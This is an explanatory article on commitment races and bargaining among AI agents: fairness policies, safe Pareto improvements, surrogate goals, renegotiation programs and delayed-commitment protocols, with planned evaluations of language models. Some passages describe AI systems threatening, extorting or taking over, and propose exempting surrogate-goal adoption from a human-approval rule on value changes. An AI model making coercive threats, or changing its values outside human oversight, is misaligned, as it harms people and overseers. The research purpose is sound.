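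The two rules agree in simple symmetrical problems. For example, if the most Bob could get were 1 − x instead of 1 − x², both rules would give each side one half. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* identifies asymmetric bargaining problems as the ones where such differences of principle become an important obstacle.

Yudkowsky's policy works well for a small disagreement like this one. Alice thinks Bob deserves 0.618 and he demands 0.667, so she accepts just under 93% of the time. But a commenter on Samin's proposal doubted that disagreements would usually be so small. Real disputes are far more complicated than dividing a pie, and if the two sides' ideas of fairness differ enough, following the policy could be almost as bad as never giving in.

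Alice could revise her idea of fairness when others keep rejecting it, but that would give them a reason to reject it. Samin thinks that children learning to play with each other can revise their ideas this way, but that an adult dealing with aliens probably shouldn't.

### Meeting at an outcome that is worse for both

In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested a different way to handle disagreements about fairness, in which both sides accept a somewhat worse deal rather than risk no deal.

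His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds by agents that can read each other's code. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that Alice cooperates in all four. This would give her 9 points and him 14. By accepting, she would get one point more than from mutual defection, but then anyone who could read her code would offer her only this deal.

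Now suppose Bob sincerely believes that a fair split is 11 for Alice and 13 for him, while Alice believes it is 12 each. If she accepted his split, she would reward him for his belief. But she can safely accept an outcome that gives her 10 and him 11, because he gets less than the 12 he would have had by agreeing with her. Both still do better than if they had always defected.

To find such an outcome, each side makes a list that begins with the division it considers fair. Each later entry is worse for that side and slightly worse for the other. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent starts with 100 each, then offers to take 98 and give the other side 99, then 96 and 98. Both sides move down their lists until they reach an outcome both can accept. Bob can't gain by starting from a more self-serving idea of fairness, because every further step Alice takes to accommodate him also lowers his payoff.

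Stuart Armstrong suggested a version in which Alice holds Bob's payoff at what she thinks he deserves and lowers only her own, and Bob does the same for her. Each ends up with what the other considers fair. In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions, Alice gets 0.577 and Bob gets 0.618. If she had instead accepted Bob's demand 93% of the time, he would have averaged about the same, but she would have averaged only 0.535.

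The drawback is that Bob's payoff now depends only on Alice's idea of fairness. He can hurt her by exaggerating what he deserves and lose nothing himself, so he might do it out of spite or threaten to do it. The small losses in Yudkowsky's version give him a reason not to. Armstrong's version can also waste most of the pie when both sides exaggerate. If Alice and Bob each claim to deserve 90 out of 100, they get 10 each.

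*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

DiGiovanni accepts that two agents who both use the stepwise procedure will avoid conflict without rewarding each other for larger demands. The difficulty is getting both to use it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* gives the example of Friendly, an AI that shares human values, and Clippy, an AI that doesn't. Clippy opts out of the procedure because it is very confident that Friendly will back down if they don't use it, and it doesn't mind conflict much. It also expects Friendly to demand more once the procedure has removed the danger of conflict.

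For example, suppose Clippy intends to demand 70 out of 100 and thinks there is a 90% chance that Friendly will back down. If a fight is worth nothing to Clippy, it expects 63 by staying out. If it joins, Friendly no longer fears a fight and insists on half, so Clippy expects no more than 50. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident, but says that this would need a separate argument.

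Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy joins than it would have demanded otherwise. But Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have done if it had believed Clippy was staying out. This may be harder than verifying most other commitments, because it concerns a situation that never arises.

### A fairness rule that doesn't reward threats

Some rules for dividing gains give agents a reason to become more dangerous. Suppose Alice and Bob can divide $100, and each gets nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. Now suppose Bob buys a machine that would cost Alice $40 if they disagreed. Agreeing now leaves them $140 better off in total than disagreeing, and the Nash solution gives each of them half of that gain. Alice ends up with $30 and Bob with $70, even though he never uses the machine.

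In 2022 a writer who goes by Diffractor proposed an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In this calculation, the players move in a random order. With two players, whoever goes first takes as much of the gain as possible while leaving the other just enough to go along, and the other then claims whatever further gain they can find together. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get in the two orders. Under this method, Bob would gain nothing from owning his machine if it could hurt Alice equally whatever she did.

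The ROSE value doesn't remove every incentive to threaten. Bob can still gain something from a machine that hurts Alice unless she chooses what he wants. Some bargaining problems also have several ROSE solutions, so the parties may have to bargain about which to use.

DiGiovanni is not especially excited about searching for more attractive symmetrical rules, because it doesn't address an agent's incentive to reject every such rule. Clippy, for example, opts out because it expects to get more by making an unfair demand, not because it disagrees with Friendly about what is fair.

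### Whether capable agents would all bargain fairly

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly when someone appears to have committed. He developed his own decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would have to defect against each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommends similar doubt about the idea that when two agents split $10, whoever commits first gets $9.

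DiGiovanni considers this comparison misleading, because the usual Prisoner's Dilemma is a collective action problem, whereas dividing $10 is a bargaining problem.

According to DiGiovanni, Yudkowsky's policy can solve bargaining only under one of two assumptions. Either nearly all agents capable enough for high-stakes bargaining will adopt it, or an agent that adopts it can count on the other side to best-respond.

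If agents must commit before they communicate, it is hard to see how they would all adopt the policy unless they reasoned in much the same way and each treated its own decision as determining the others'. Even agents with the same decision theory may have different decision procedures. They may also commit before they are at their most capable, particularly in a race.

Agents that make fair demands might do better over time and so become more common. In the discussion under DiGiovanni's post, a commenter argued that agents following theories like Yudkowsky's would gain more resources. DiGiovanni replied that an agent benefits from being the kind that others treat well after observing it. A fair demand brings no such benefit if the others commit before they see it. So an agent could learn from experience to make fair demands openly without learning to make them when its counterpart can't see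 them.

Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that truly rational agents will probably handle these situations well, but isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be that rational. Their designers might rely on textbook theories in which agents simply best-respond. Or an AI might pick up such ideas early in its development and get caught in a commitment race before outgrowing them.

Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic. Human cultures have developed ideas of fairness that help people with different interests get along without encouraging exploiters, and AI systems could learn from that record. Bullies also gain less when more of the agents they might meet are prepared to resist them.

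Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to generalise that into a decision theory, even an informal one. He thought clever agents might instead try to win commitment races by whatever tricks they could find, or combine racing with trade and cooperation.

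Yudkowsky accepted that there was a basic problem he didn't know how to solve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. When Dai later asked Samin for a formal theory that implied the fair policy, Samin recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem. The policy is a clear recommendation for dividing a pie, but nobody in these exchanges could derive it from a general account of rational choice.

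Dai also questioned whether AI systems would be better at this than people. People often give in to threats, and AI systems may learn from people or defer to them. Kokotajlo replied that society mostly functions even though people give in. For example, most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. Dai was not reassured, because exploiters today need to keep their victims alive and reasonably content, which limits what they can demand. A future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that serves the exploiter and let that AI take over.

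### Whether the other side will adapt

Alice accepts a demand for 60 just under 5/6 of the time to influence what Bob demands. This works only if Bob chooses his demand based on her policy. Alice doesn't base her policy on his, because he could then exploit her, and DiGiovanni asks why she should expect Bob to behave differently.

Martín Soto pointed out that Bob can use the same kind of policy to influence Alice as she uses to influence him. Suppose he thinks a fair split gives him 60 and her 40. If she demands 50, he accepts just under 80% of the time, so she averages just under 40, which gives her a reason to accept his idea of fairness.

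Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would compete to be one level more sophisticated than each other. He said that one should refuse anything less than $9 out of $10 against an opponent that did play this way, and that no amount of sophistication would help the opponent.

Soto agreed that superintelligent agents could adopt Yudkowsky's approach but saw no reason to think that most would. An agent that believes early on that most others are simulating it and adapting to it will want to be stubborn. Soto also regarded the principle that a policy shouldn't reward sophistication as itself an idea of fairness, which other agents may not share.

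Samin claims that Alice should treat a "stone", an opponent that can't change its behaviour, like anyone else who makes the same demand. Dai objected that you would certainly swerve if a boulder, or an animal too simple to predict your actions, were heading for your car. Agents would therefore gain by making themselves look like part of nature. Samin replied that you should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody created to make you swerve. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about the boulder's past, as with Lee's rocks.

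Even if Alice can tell the difference, Bob may already have committed to an unfair demand, as DiGiovanni argued in a 2026 reply to Samin. That commitment would be unwise if Bob knew that Alice followed the fair policy, but he may have made it when he expected her to follow a different one.

Suppose Bob has to commit to demanding either 50 or 60 before he knows Alice's policy. He thinks she will either accept anything or follow the fair policy, under which she has an 82% chance of accepting a demand for 60. By demanding 60, he gains 10 if she accepts anything and loses only 0.8 on average if she follows the fair policy. He should therefore demand 60 if he thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that she accepts anything.

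Refusing just often enough to deter someone who knows Alice's policy thus does little to deter someone who is unsure of it. Alice could refuse more often. If Bob expected a fair-minded Alice to accept a demand for 60 only half the time, he would make that demand only if he thought there was more than a two-thirds chance that she was instead someone who accepts any demand. But if Bob had already committed to demanding 60, accepting only half the time would earn Alice 20 on average instead of 32.8.

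Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion under his 2013 post. If some agents accept unfair deals, the rest must be strict enough that making unfair demands still doesn't benefit the demander overall. How strict Alice should be therefore depends on how many agents Bob thinks will accept unfair deals. If she tries to find out what he thinks before setting her policy, she risks letting her policy depend on him.

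### What the policy achieves without agreement

Alice can benefit from the fair policy even if other agents don't adopt it. The program Firm swerves only for programs that swerve against it. Against Always Dare, Firm scores nine points less than Always Swerve does. A softer version, which dares in response to a dare only 6% of the time, scores 0.54 points less than Always Swerve.

Both versions gain half a point over Always Swerve if Bob sees Alice's program before choosing his own, because he then swerves instead of daring. Firm is better than Always Swerve only if Bob is more than 18 times as likely to adapt to Alice's program as to have already submitted Always Dare. The softer version is better if he is more than about 1.1 times as likely. The softer version therefore makes it much less risky for Alice to resist unfair demands when she doesn't know whether Bob will adapt. But if she is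 confident enough that he will, she still does best by submitting Always Dare.

The policy also limits the loss when both sides follow it but disagree about what is fair. If Alice thinks 50 each is fair and Bob thinks he should get 60, he accepts her demand almost 80% of the time, and she accepts his slightly more often. Whichever of them makes the demand, they lose about a fifth of the pie on average instead of all of it. With Armstrong's version of the stepwise procedure, Alice would get 40 and Bob 50, so they would lose only a tenth.

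These gains are possible only if each side can respond to the other's demands. If Alice and Bob have both thrown out their steering wheels, neither can choose to swerve with 94% probability.

DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be uncommon, but some AI systems may have values or beliefs that make the risk of conflict seem worth taking. DiGiovanni therefore thinks it is probably a mistake to train AI systems to follow the fair policy "with no other robustness measures", and favours adding safeguards, such as safe Pareto improvements, that make conflict less harmful when demands are still incompatible.

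## Agreements that make incompatible demands less costly

Even if Alice and Bob can't be sure their demands will be compatible, they can agree beforehand to make a clash less harmful. Such an agreement can be a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Each agent can still demand what it would have demanded anyway, so the agents don't need to agree on what is fair.

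For example, two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have, without either having to fight.

### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea with an example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want the oil-rich desert between them. Each government appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

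| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better for each country whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise one. The remaining four cells form a game of Chicken, in which war follows if both sides make demands.

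The governments trust their representatives' judgement but can't say how likely war is. They can still improve matters if each gives its representative the same new instruction, on condition that the other does too. The representative must not raise an army, and must treat the outcome where both sides demand the desert as if it were as bad as war.

The representatives now face a game with the same payoffs as the armed one. If they would both have demanded the desert with armies, they both demand it without armies. They count this as −3, but each country gets 1. Every other outcome gives the countries what they would have got before, so neither government can lose by the change.

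The second half of the instruction is essential. If the governments only banned armies, each representative would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both would demand it, and each country would get a payoff of 1. The change would not be safe, because a country whose representative would otherwise have won the desert unopposed would get 1 instead of 2.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The governments don't need to estimate the chance of war, but an example shows what they might gain. In the armed game's symmetric equilibrium, each side demands the desert a quarter of the time, so the chance of war is 1 in 16 and each country's average payoff is 0.75. The new instruction raises that average to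 1.

### Surrogate goals

In the Demand Game, both governments have to change their instructions. But an agent may sometimes be able to make conflict less harmful on its own by adopting a surrogate goal. A surrogate goal is something the agent starts to care about so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally cared about.

Suppose Bob demands $30 from Alice and threatens to burn down her barn. The barn is worth $100 to her, and burning it would cost him $10. She gives in 70% of the time, and he carries out the threat whenever she refuses. He gains $18 on average, and she loses $51.

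Now suppose Alice makes herself care about a worthless plaster statue as much as she cares about the barn. Smashing it would cost Bob only $9. If she is as likely to give in as before, he averages $18.30 by threatening the statue, so he leaves the barn alone. By her original values, her average loss falls to $21.

Alice can get this result without changing her values. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026), she only needs a policy of responding to threats against the statue as she would to threats against the barn. If Bob doubts that she will follow this policy, she can compensate him for the risk by choosing a statue that is even easier to smash.

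The scheme fails if Alice becomes less likely to give in when Bob threatens the statue. If she gave in only half the time, Bob would average $10.50 and would go back to threatening the barn.

This can start another commitment race. Once Bob has switched to threatening the statue, Alice loses nothing she originally cared about by refusing him, so she would like to commit to refusing more often. If Bob foresees this, he would like to commit to threatening only barns. If each believes they committed first, Alice refuses and Bob burns down the barn. Partly for such reasons, some researchers think surrogate goals work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.

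### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni's agenda gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before they discover the conflict. A promise by one to withdraw its demand in that case would encourage the other to demand more.

A renegotiation program offers another way out. It makes the same demand as the agent's original strategy and looks for an alternative to conflict only if the demands clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, by DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé, describes the simplest version:

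1. The program checks whether the other side has also submitted a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two original strategies met.
3. It applies its own rule for improving on that outcome, and checks what the other program's rule would give.
4. If both rules give the same result, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they play their original strategies.

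Suppose the resource is worth 100 and a fight would leave each side with −50, which is worse than giving up the whole resource. Alice's and Bob's programs both demand 60, and both have a rule that replaces fighting with a coin toss for the resource. The demands total more than 100, so the programs toss a coin, and each side gets 50 on average without either program lowering its demand. If Bob had submitted an ordinary program that insisted on 60, Alice's program would have fought it.

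DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé show that adding a renegotiation rule to a program never lowers its owner's expected payoff, provided that others don't treat the program worse for having the rule. But two programs avoid a fight only if their rules match. If Bob thinks he would win 70% of fights, his program may propose a lottery that gives him the resource 70% of the time. If Alice's program proposes an even chance, the two programs fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of agreeing on a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) the SPI selection problem.

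### What each side can safely offer

In a more flexible form of renegotiation, each program specifies a set of outcomes that it would accept instead of conflict. If the sets overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap, such that no other outcome in the overlap is better for both sides. If the sets don't overlap, the programs play their original strategies.

If Alice's set includes an outcome that gives Bob 30, he has a reason to leave the outcomes that are better for her out of his own set. She can avoid giving him that reason by adding outcomes that are no better for him than giving in completely, which would leave him with 0. So she adds every outcome in which Bob gets 0 and she gets anything from 0 to 100. Bob does the reverse. The only outcome both have added is the one in which each gets 0, perhaps because they both leave the resource alone. If they have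 no better option in common, they choose this instead of fighting, and each is 50 points better off.

The set also has to depend on the other side's program, because an extra outcome might save Alice from a fight with one opponent but replace a deal she would have preferred with another opponent.

The main theorem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* generalises this example. Under certain assumptions, each player expects to do at least as well by adding these outcomes to its set as by leaving them out. If all players add them, each gets at least as much as in its least preferred Pareto-optimal outcome. For Alice or Bob, that is the outcome in which the other takes everything.

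In the paper's example, two AI assistants are trying to schedule a meeting for their users. One user values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the other values them the other way round. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing. Both assistants may insist on their own user's favourite slot because each expects the other to give way, and then no meeting takes place. The theorem guarantees each user at least 1, the value of meeting in the third slot.

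In Chicken, each driver's least preferred efficient outcome is yielding to the other, which gives a payoff of −1. If a suitable alternative to crashing exists, such as both swerving and each paying a fine worth half a point, the theorem guarantees each driver at least −1 instead of −10.

The players' beliefs about each other's programs needn't be accurate or compatible, as long as each player chooses whatever is best by its own beliefs. Renegotiation could therefore limit the damage when two updateless agents have incompatible priors. The theorem does depend on several other assumptions:

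- **Transparency.** The players know each other's payoffs, and their programs can read each other. Each program can also verify what the other would have done in circumstances that never arose.
- **Independent choices.** Neither player can influence the other's choice of program. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* adds that each must either regard its own choice as negligible evidence about the other's, or ignore that evidence.
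- **No punishment.** Each player is certain that others won't bargain harder against its program because it offers these extra outcomes.
- **Ties.** When offering more outcomes makes no difference to a player's expected payoff, the player offers them.

The assumption about punishment is the most doubtful, even though Alice's extra outcomes give Bob nothing that he couldn't get by conceding. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the published program makes its offer to any program of the same general type, however hard that program bargains. Bob can therefore narrow his own set to the outcomes he likes best and still rely on Alice's offer if this fails. An obvious repair is for Alice to make the offer only if Bob doesn't bargain harder because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this looks straightforward but has yet to confirm formally that it works.

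### Why the guarantee stops there

Getting 0 out of 100 each is a poor result for Alice and Bob, even if it is better than fighting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that renegotiating several times may gain them almost nothing more, even if every round leaves both sides better off than the last.

Suppose there are ten rounds and Alice and Bob each start with a payoff of 0. In every round, each side slightly raises the limit it sets on the other's payoff. Alice believes that Bob will let her have 99 by the last round, provided that she keeps making some concession to him, so she raises his limit by only 0.1 a round. Bob believes the same about her and does the same. Both payoffs rise in every round, but after ten rounds each side has only 1.

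The same argument works for any fixed number of rounds, and the final gain can be arbitrarily small. The beliefs used in the argument satisfy all the theorem's assumptions, so no stronger guarantee follows from those assumptions. Alice and Bob may well do better with other beliefs, but renegotiation can't guarantee it.

### Whether cheaper conflict leads to higher demands

Renegotiation takes both demands as given and deals with any conflict between them afterwards, so it doesn't remove an agent's incentive to make its demand independent of the other side's. If Alice had reason to commit to 60 before learning what Bob would demand, she still has reason to when renegotiation is possible.

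It may even make her more willing to do so. In ordinary Chicken, daring is better for Alice than swerving only if the chance that Bob dares is below 1/19. Now suppose both drivers know that, if they both dare, their programs will replace the crash with an outcome worth −1 to each. If Bob swerves, Alice gets 0 by daring and −0.5 by swerving. If he dares, she gets −1 either way. So daring is never worse for her, however likely Bob is to dare.

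A driver gets no more from a clash than from yielding, so neither driver has a reason to seek a clash. Neither has a reason to fear one either, so both may dare and get −1 each, when more cautious drivers would both have swerved and got −0.5. This outcome is still nine points better than crashing. The change in how they bargain is safe for any given pair of original strategies, but the drivers may choose different original strategies because they expect the change.

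Higher demands do more harm when one side isn't taking part in the agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob can each demand 60 or 40 of the resource. If both demand 40, they divide the remaining 20 equally. Alice thinks there is a 15% chance that Bob will demand 60. The table shows her average payoff from each demand.

| What follows a clash | Alice demands 60 | Alice demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A fight, worth −50 to each | 43.5 | 48.5 |
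| A fallback, worth 0 to each | 51 | 48.5 |

Alice demands 40 if she expects a clash to lead to a fight, and 60 if she expects it to lead to the fallback. If she demands 60 because she expects the fallback, but Bob is an ordinary program that also demands 60, they fight. If she hadn't known about renegotiation, she would have demanded 40 and they wouldn't have fought.

Bob may also refuse to take part if he thinks that doing so would lead Alice to demand more from him. DiGiovanni describes two conditions that her strategy might have to meet before he would agree:

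- **Participation independence:** Alice demands the same as she would have if Bob hadn't taken part.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** Alice demands the same as she would have if she had known, before setting her demand, that Bob wouldn't take part.

Suppose Alice's program demands 60 from participants and 40 from everyone else, which violates participation independence. If Bob demands 60, he gets 0 by taking part and 60 by staying out, so he stays out. If Alice's program instead demands 60 from everyone, he gets 0 by taking part and −50 by staying out, so he takes part. Renegotiation programs chosen independently satisfy participation independence because they make the same demand as the original strategy, and Alice can't adjust that strategy to Bob's choice.

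Alice can violate foreknowledge independence even if she demands 60 from everyone. In the example, she would have demanded only 40 if she had known that Bob wouldn't take part. This gives Bob a reason to refuse early and publicly, because if she hears of his refusal in time, she lowers her demand to 40 and he can take 60. The two sides could then race over whether to take part in the agreement, much as they would otherwise have raced over demands.

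DiGiovanni considers the case for participation independence simple and the case for foreknowledge independence less clear, although some researchers think foreknowledge independence is important. Its main attraction is that if expecting to renegotiate doesn't lead Alice to demand more, she is no more likely to end up fighting those who won't renegotiate.

One way to achieve this is to have the demands set by someone who fears a clash as much as before. The representatives in the Demand Game do so because they have to treat a harmless clash as if it were war. Surrogate goals can have the same effect if the agent adopts them before setting its demands. If Alice already cares about the statue when she sets her demands, she will be careful about provoking threats against it. If she sets her demands first, knowing that any threats will target a statue she doesn't yet care about, she has much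 less reason for restraint.

The incentive to ignore others can also discourage agents from using safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that fears exploitation may avoid studying its opponent closely and rely on rough signs, such as whether the opponent uses these improvements. If it bargains harder against every opponent that does, those opponents lose by being recognised. James Faville and Finnveden raised this possibility, which DiGiovanni lists as another objection to assuming that nobody will be punished for offering to renegotiate. Alice's program can defend itself by making its offer conditional on how Bob would have treated someone else, but only if she can verify this.

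### Promises that others can check afterwards

Aliceland may find it very hard to confirm that Bobbesia's representative really treats a harmless clash as if it were war, especially if the representative is human. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study agreements that need only promises about visible behaviour. Anyone watching the game can tell whether the players have kept these promises, so courts can enforce them, or the players may keep them to protect their reputations.

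The main example is a dispute between two countries over a sea passage that melting ice has opened. Each country can claim the whole passage or only the disputed part, and can back its claim with its navy or just announce it. If only one country claims the whole passage, it provokes international outrage and does badly. So by default, both claim only the disputed part and play a version of Chicken over whether to send their navies.

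The countries can instead settle the matter with what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. The words have no effect in themselves, but the countries have promised to act on them in a particular way. The table shows how the payoffs change.

| What the countries choose | Payoffs by default | What they do after the token game | Average payoffs after the token game |
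|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose announcement | 2, 2 | Usually both claim the whole passage, and a draw decides which one sends its navy | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Only the first chooses navy | 5, 0 | Both claim the whole passage, and the first has a two-thirds chance of being the one to send its navy | 5, 2 |
| Both choose navy | −10, −10 | Both claim the disputed part, and a coin toss decides whether both send navies or both make announcements | −4, −4 |

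The token game gives the two countries a higher total payoff because controlling the whole passage is worth disproportionately more than controlling part of it. When both countries claim all of it and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, for a total of 7. The default choices give them at most 5 in total.

Each country might be confident of winning and getting 5. No single settlement could satisfy both, since none gives both more than 3.5. But they can both accept the token game, because each of its outcomes is at least as good for both countries as the default outcome it replaces.

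The token game also avoids encouraging aggression. Each payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff, plus 2, and rescaling all the payoffs this way doesn't change which choice is best. By default, a country does better by sending its navy if the chance that the other will do so is below 3/13, or about 23%. The threshold for writing "navy" in the token game is the same. To keep it there, the countries have to accept that if both write "navy", they still go to war half the time.

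Sauerberg and Oesterheld consider two other kinds of promise, one of which is to give up an option. Suppose Alice is a lawyer who would normally put loopholes in a contract, so Bob insists on a simple contract that leaves her little room for them. If she promises publicly not to use loopholes, he can accept a more flexible contract that is better for both.

The other kind requires players to reveal credibly what they would have done by default, and then do something that depends on it. If all players can do this and commit jointly, a safe Pareto improvement exists whenever some outcome that might occur by default could be made better for at least one player without making anyone else worse off. Renegotiation programs also work out what the original strategies would have done before looking for something better.

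Finding a suitable promise can be hard. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that deciding whether players could benefit safely by giving up some options is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large game. When the players can use lotteries, as in the sea passage dispute, a computer can efficiently decide whether a suitable token game exists. Either way, both sides have to make their promises before the dispute is settled, which may not be possible if one of them has already sent its navy.

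### Commitments that bind after a delay

Both AI systems in DiGiovanni's example commit to their demands before they can see each other's. A proposal called the boomerang protocol lets agents see each other's commitments before they are bound by them. Agents publish their commitments through a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, and each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed period. In Chicken, this is like throwing out a steering wheel that flies back a minute later, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

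Suppose Alice publishes a commitment to dare, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen hers. Each has a minute to decide whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. Only Bob, who published second, can make his decision depend on the other driver's, so he can withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment and dare if she doesn't. If she keeps it, she gets 0 and he gets −1.

The delay could easily create a new race. If Alice could end her minute early, or prove to Bob that she had decided to dare, he would have to yield, so both would hurry to do this first. The protocol therefore gives everyone the same delay. Agents submit their final decisions encrypted and reveal them only when the delay ends. Anyone who learns of a decision too soon can cancel the commitment. Submitting a decision very quickly might suggest that an agent doesn't mean to withdraw, so the protocol may also need a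 minimum wait.

The protocol is designed to have only one race, at the start, to publish first. Alice still gains by publishing before Bob, and she may do so with hardly any thought. But both drivers now have time to discover that their commitments clash, which may not be obvious in more complicated disputes, and to look for a better arrangement.

A further rule helps the drivers reach an agreement. In an example where the winner gets 10 and the driver who yields gets −20, Bob offers that if Alice stops, he will stop too, publicly declare her the braver driver, and give her one point. She would get 11 and he would get −1. Alice has to withdraw her commitment first, so she needs a guarantee that Bob will keep his promise. The rule lets Bob allow her decision to depend on his later one.

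The protocol doesn't force Bob to take the safe option. He might still keep his commitment to dare because he hopes to frighten Alice into withdrawing or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. An agent could also evade the secrecy rule by announcing its decision and paying a trusted intermediary to encrypt and submit it.

The most serious difficulty is getting agents to adopt the protocol. An agent that can commit credibly outside it has no reason to wait, and one that expects to be fast or ruthless has the least reason to join. Agents would probably accept the protocol more readily before they know who will have the advantage.

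### Keeping such agreements possible

DiGiovanni thinks AI systems capable of causing a catastrophic conflict will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's intervention, since all sides benefit. The agenda is mainly about why this might not happen. Early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, could make crude commitments that rule out such agreements later, or give others less reason to take part.

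Even a sensible safety rule could have this effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the system could not adopt one to make further conflict less harmful. DiGiovanni suggests exempting surrogate goals from the rule when consulting humans is impossible.

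The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun testing whether current language models would make such mistakes. The agenda lists several kinds of failure to look for:

- A model recommends or makes an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for one.
- It doesn't suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help.
- It misunderstands the concept even after reading an explanation, or rejects it because of an obvious mistake about the other side's incentives.
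- It is overconfident about questions on which experts disagree.
- It makes a high-stakes decision without looking into alternatives, although it has the time and tools to do so.

The researchers plan to start with simple conversations, then move to negotiations in which models delegate to other AI agents, and then to more realistic simulated environments. They also want to see whether models do better when given reading material on the subject.

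This work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published a brief report on its first tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out these agreements, according to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026). It is also building a benchmark of how well models understand and reason about them, but has very few people to do the work. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a method for further tests and discusses which behaviour is bad enough to count as an unambiguous failure.

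The agenda also reports, from informal experience, that current models are mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they can help with some tasks. This is weak evidence about how they would behave in a real negotiation. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is uncertain how much tests of today's models can reveal about later ones.

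Training models to avoid these failures could also backfire. A model that learns to be wary of commitments in general might delay the commitments that make safe Pareto improvements possible. DiGiovanni therefore prefers to correct specific errors, such as misunderstanding what an agreement would do, without changing a model's broader approach to bargaining.
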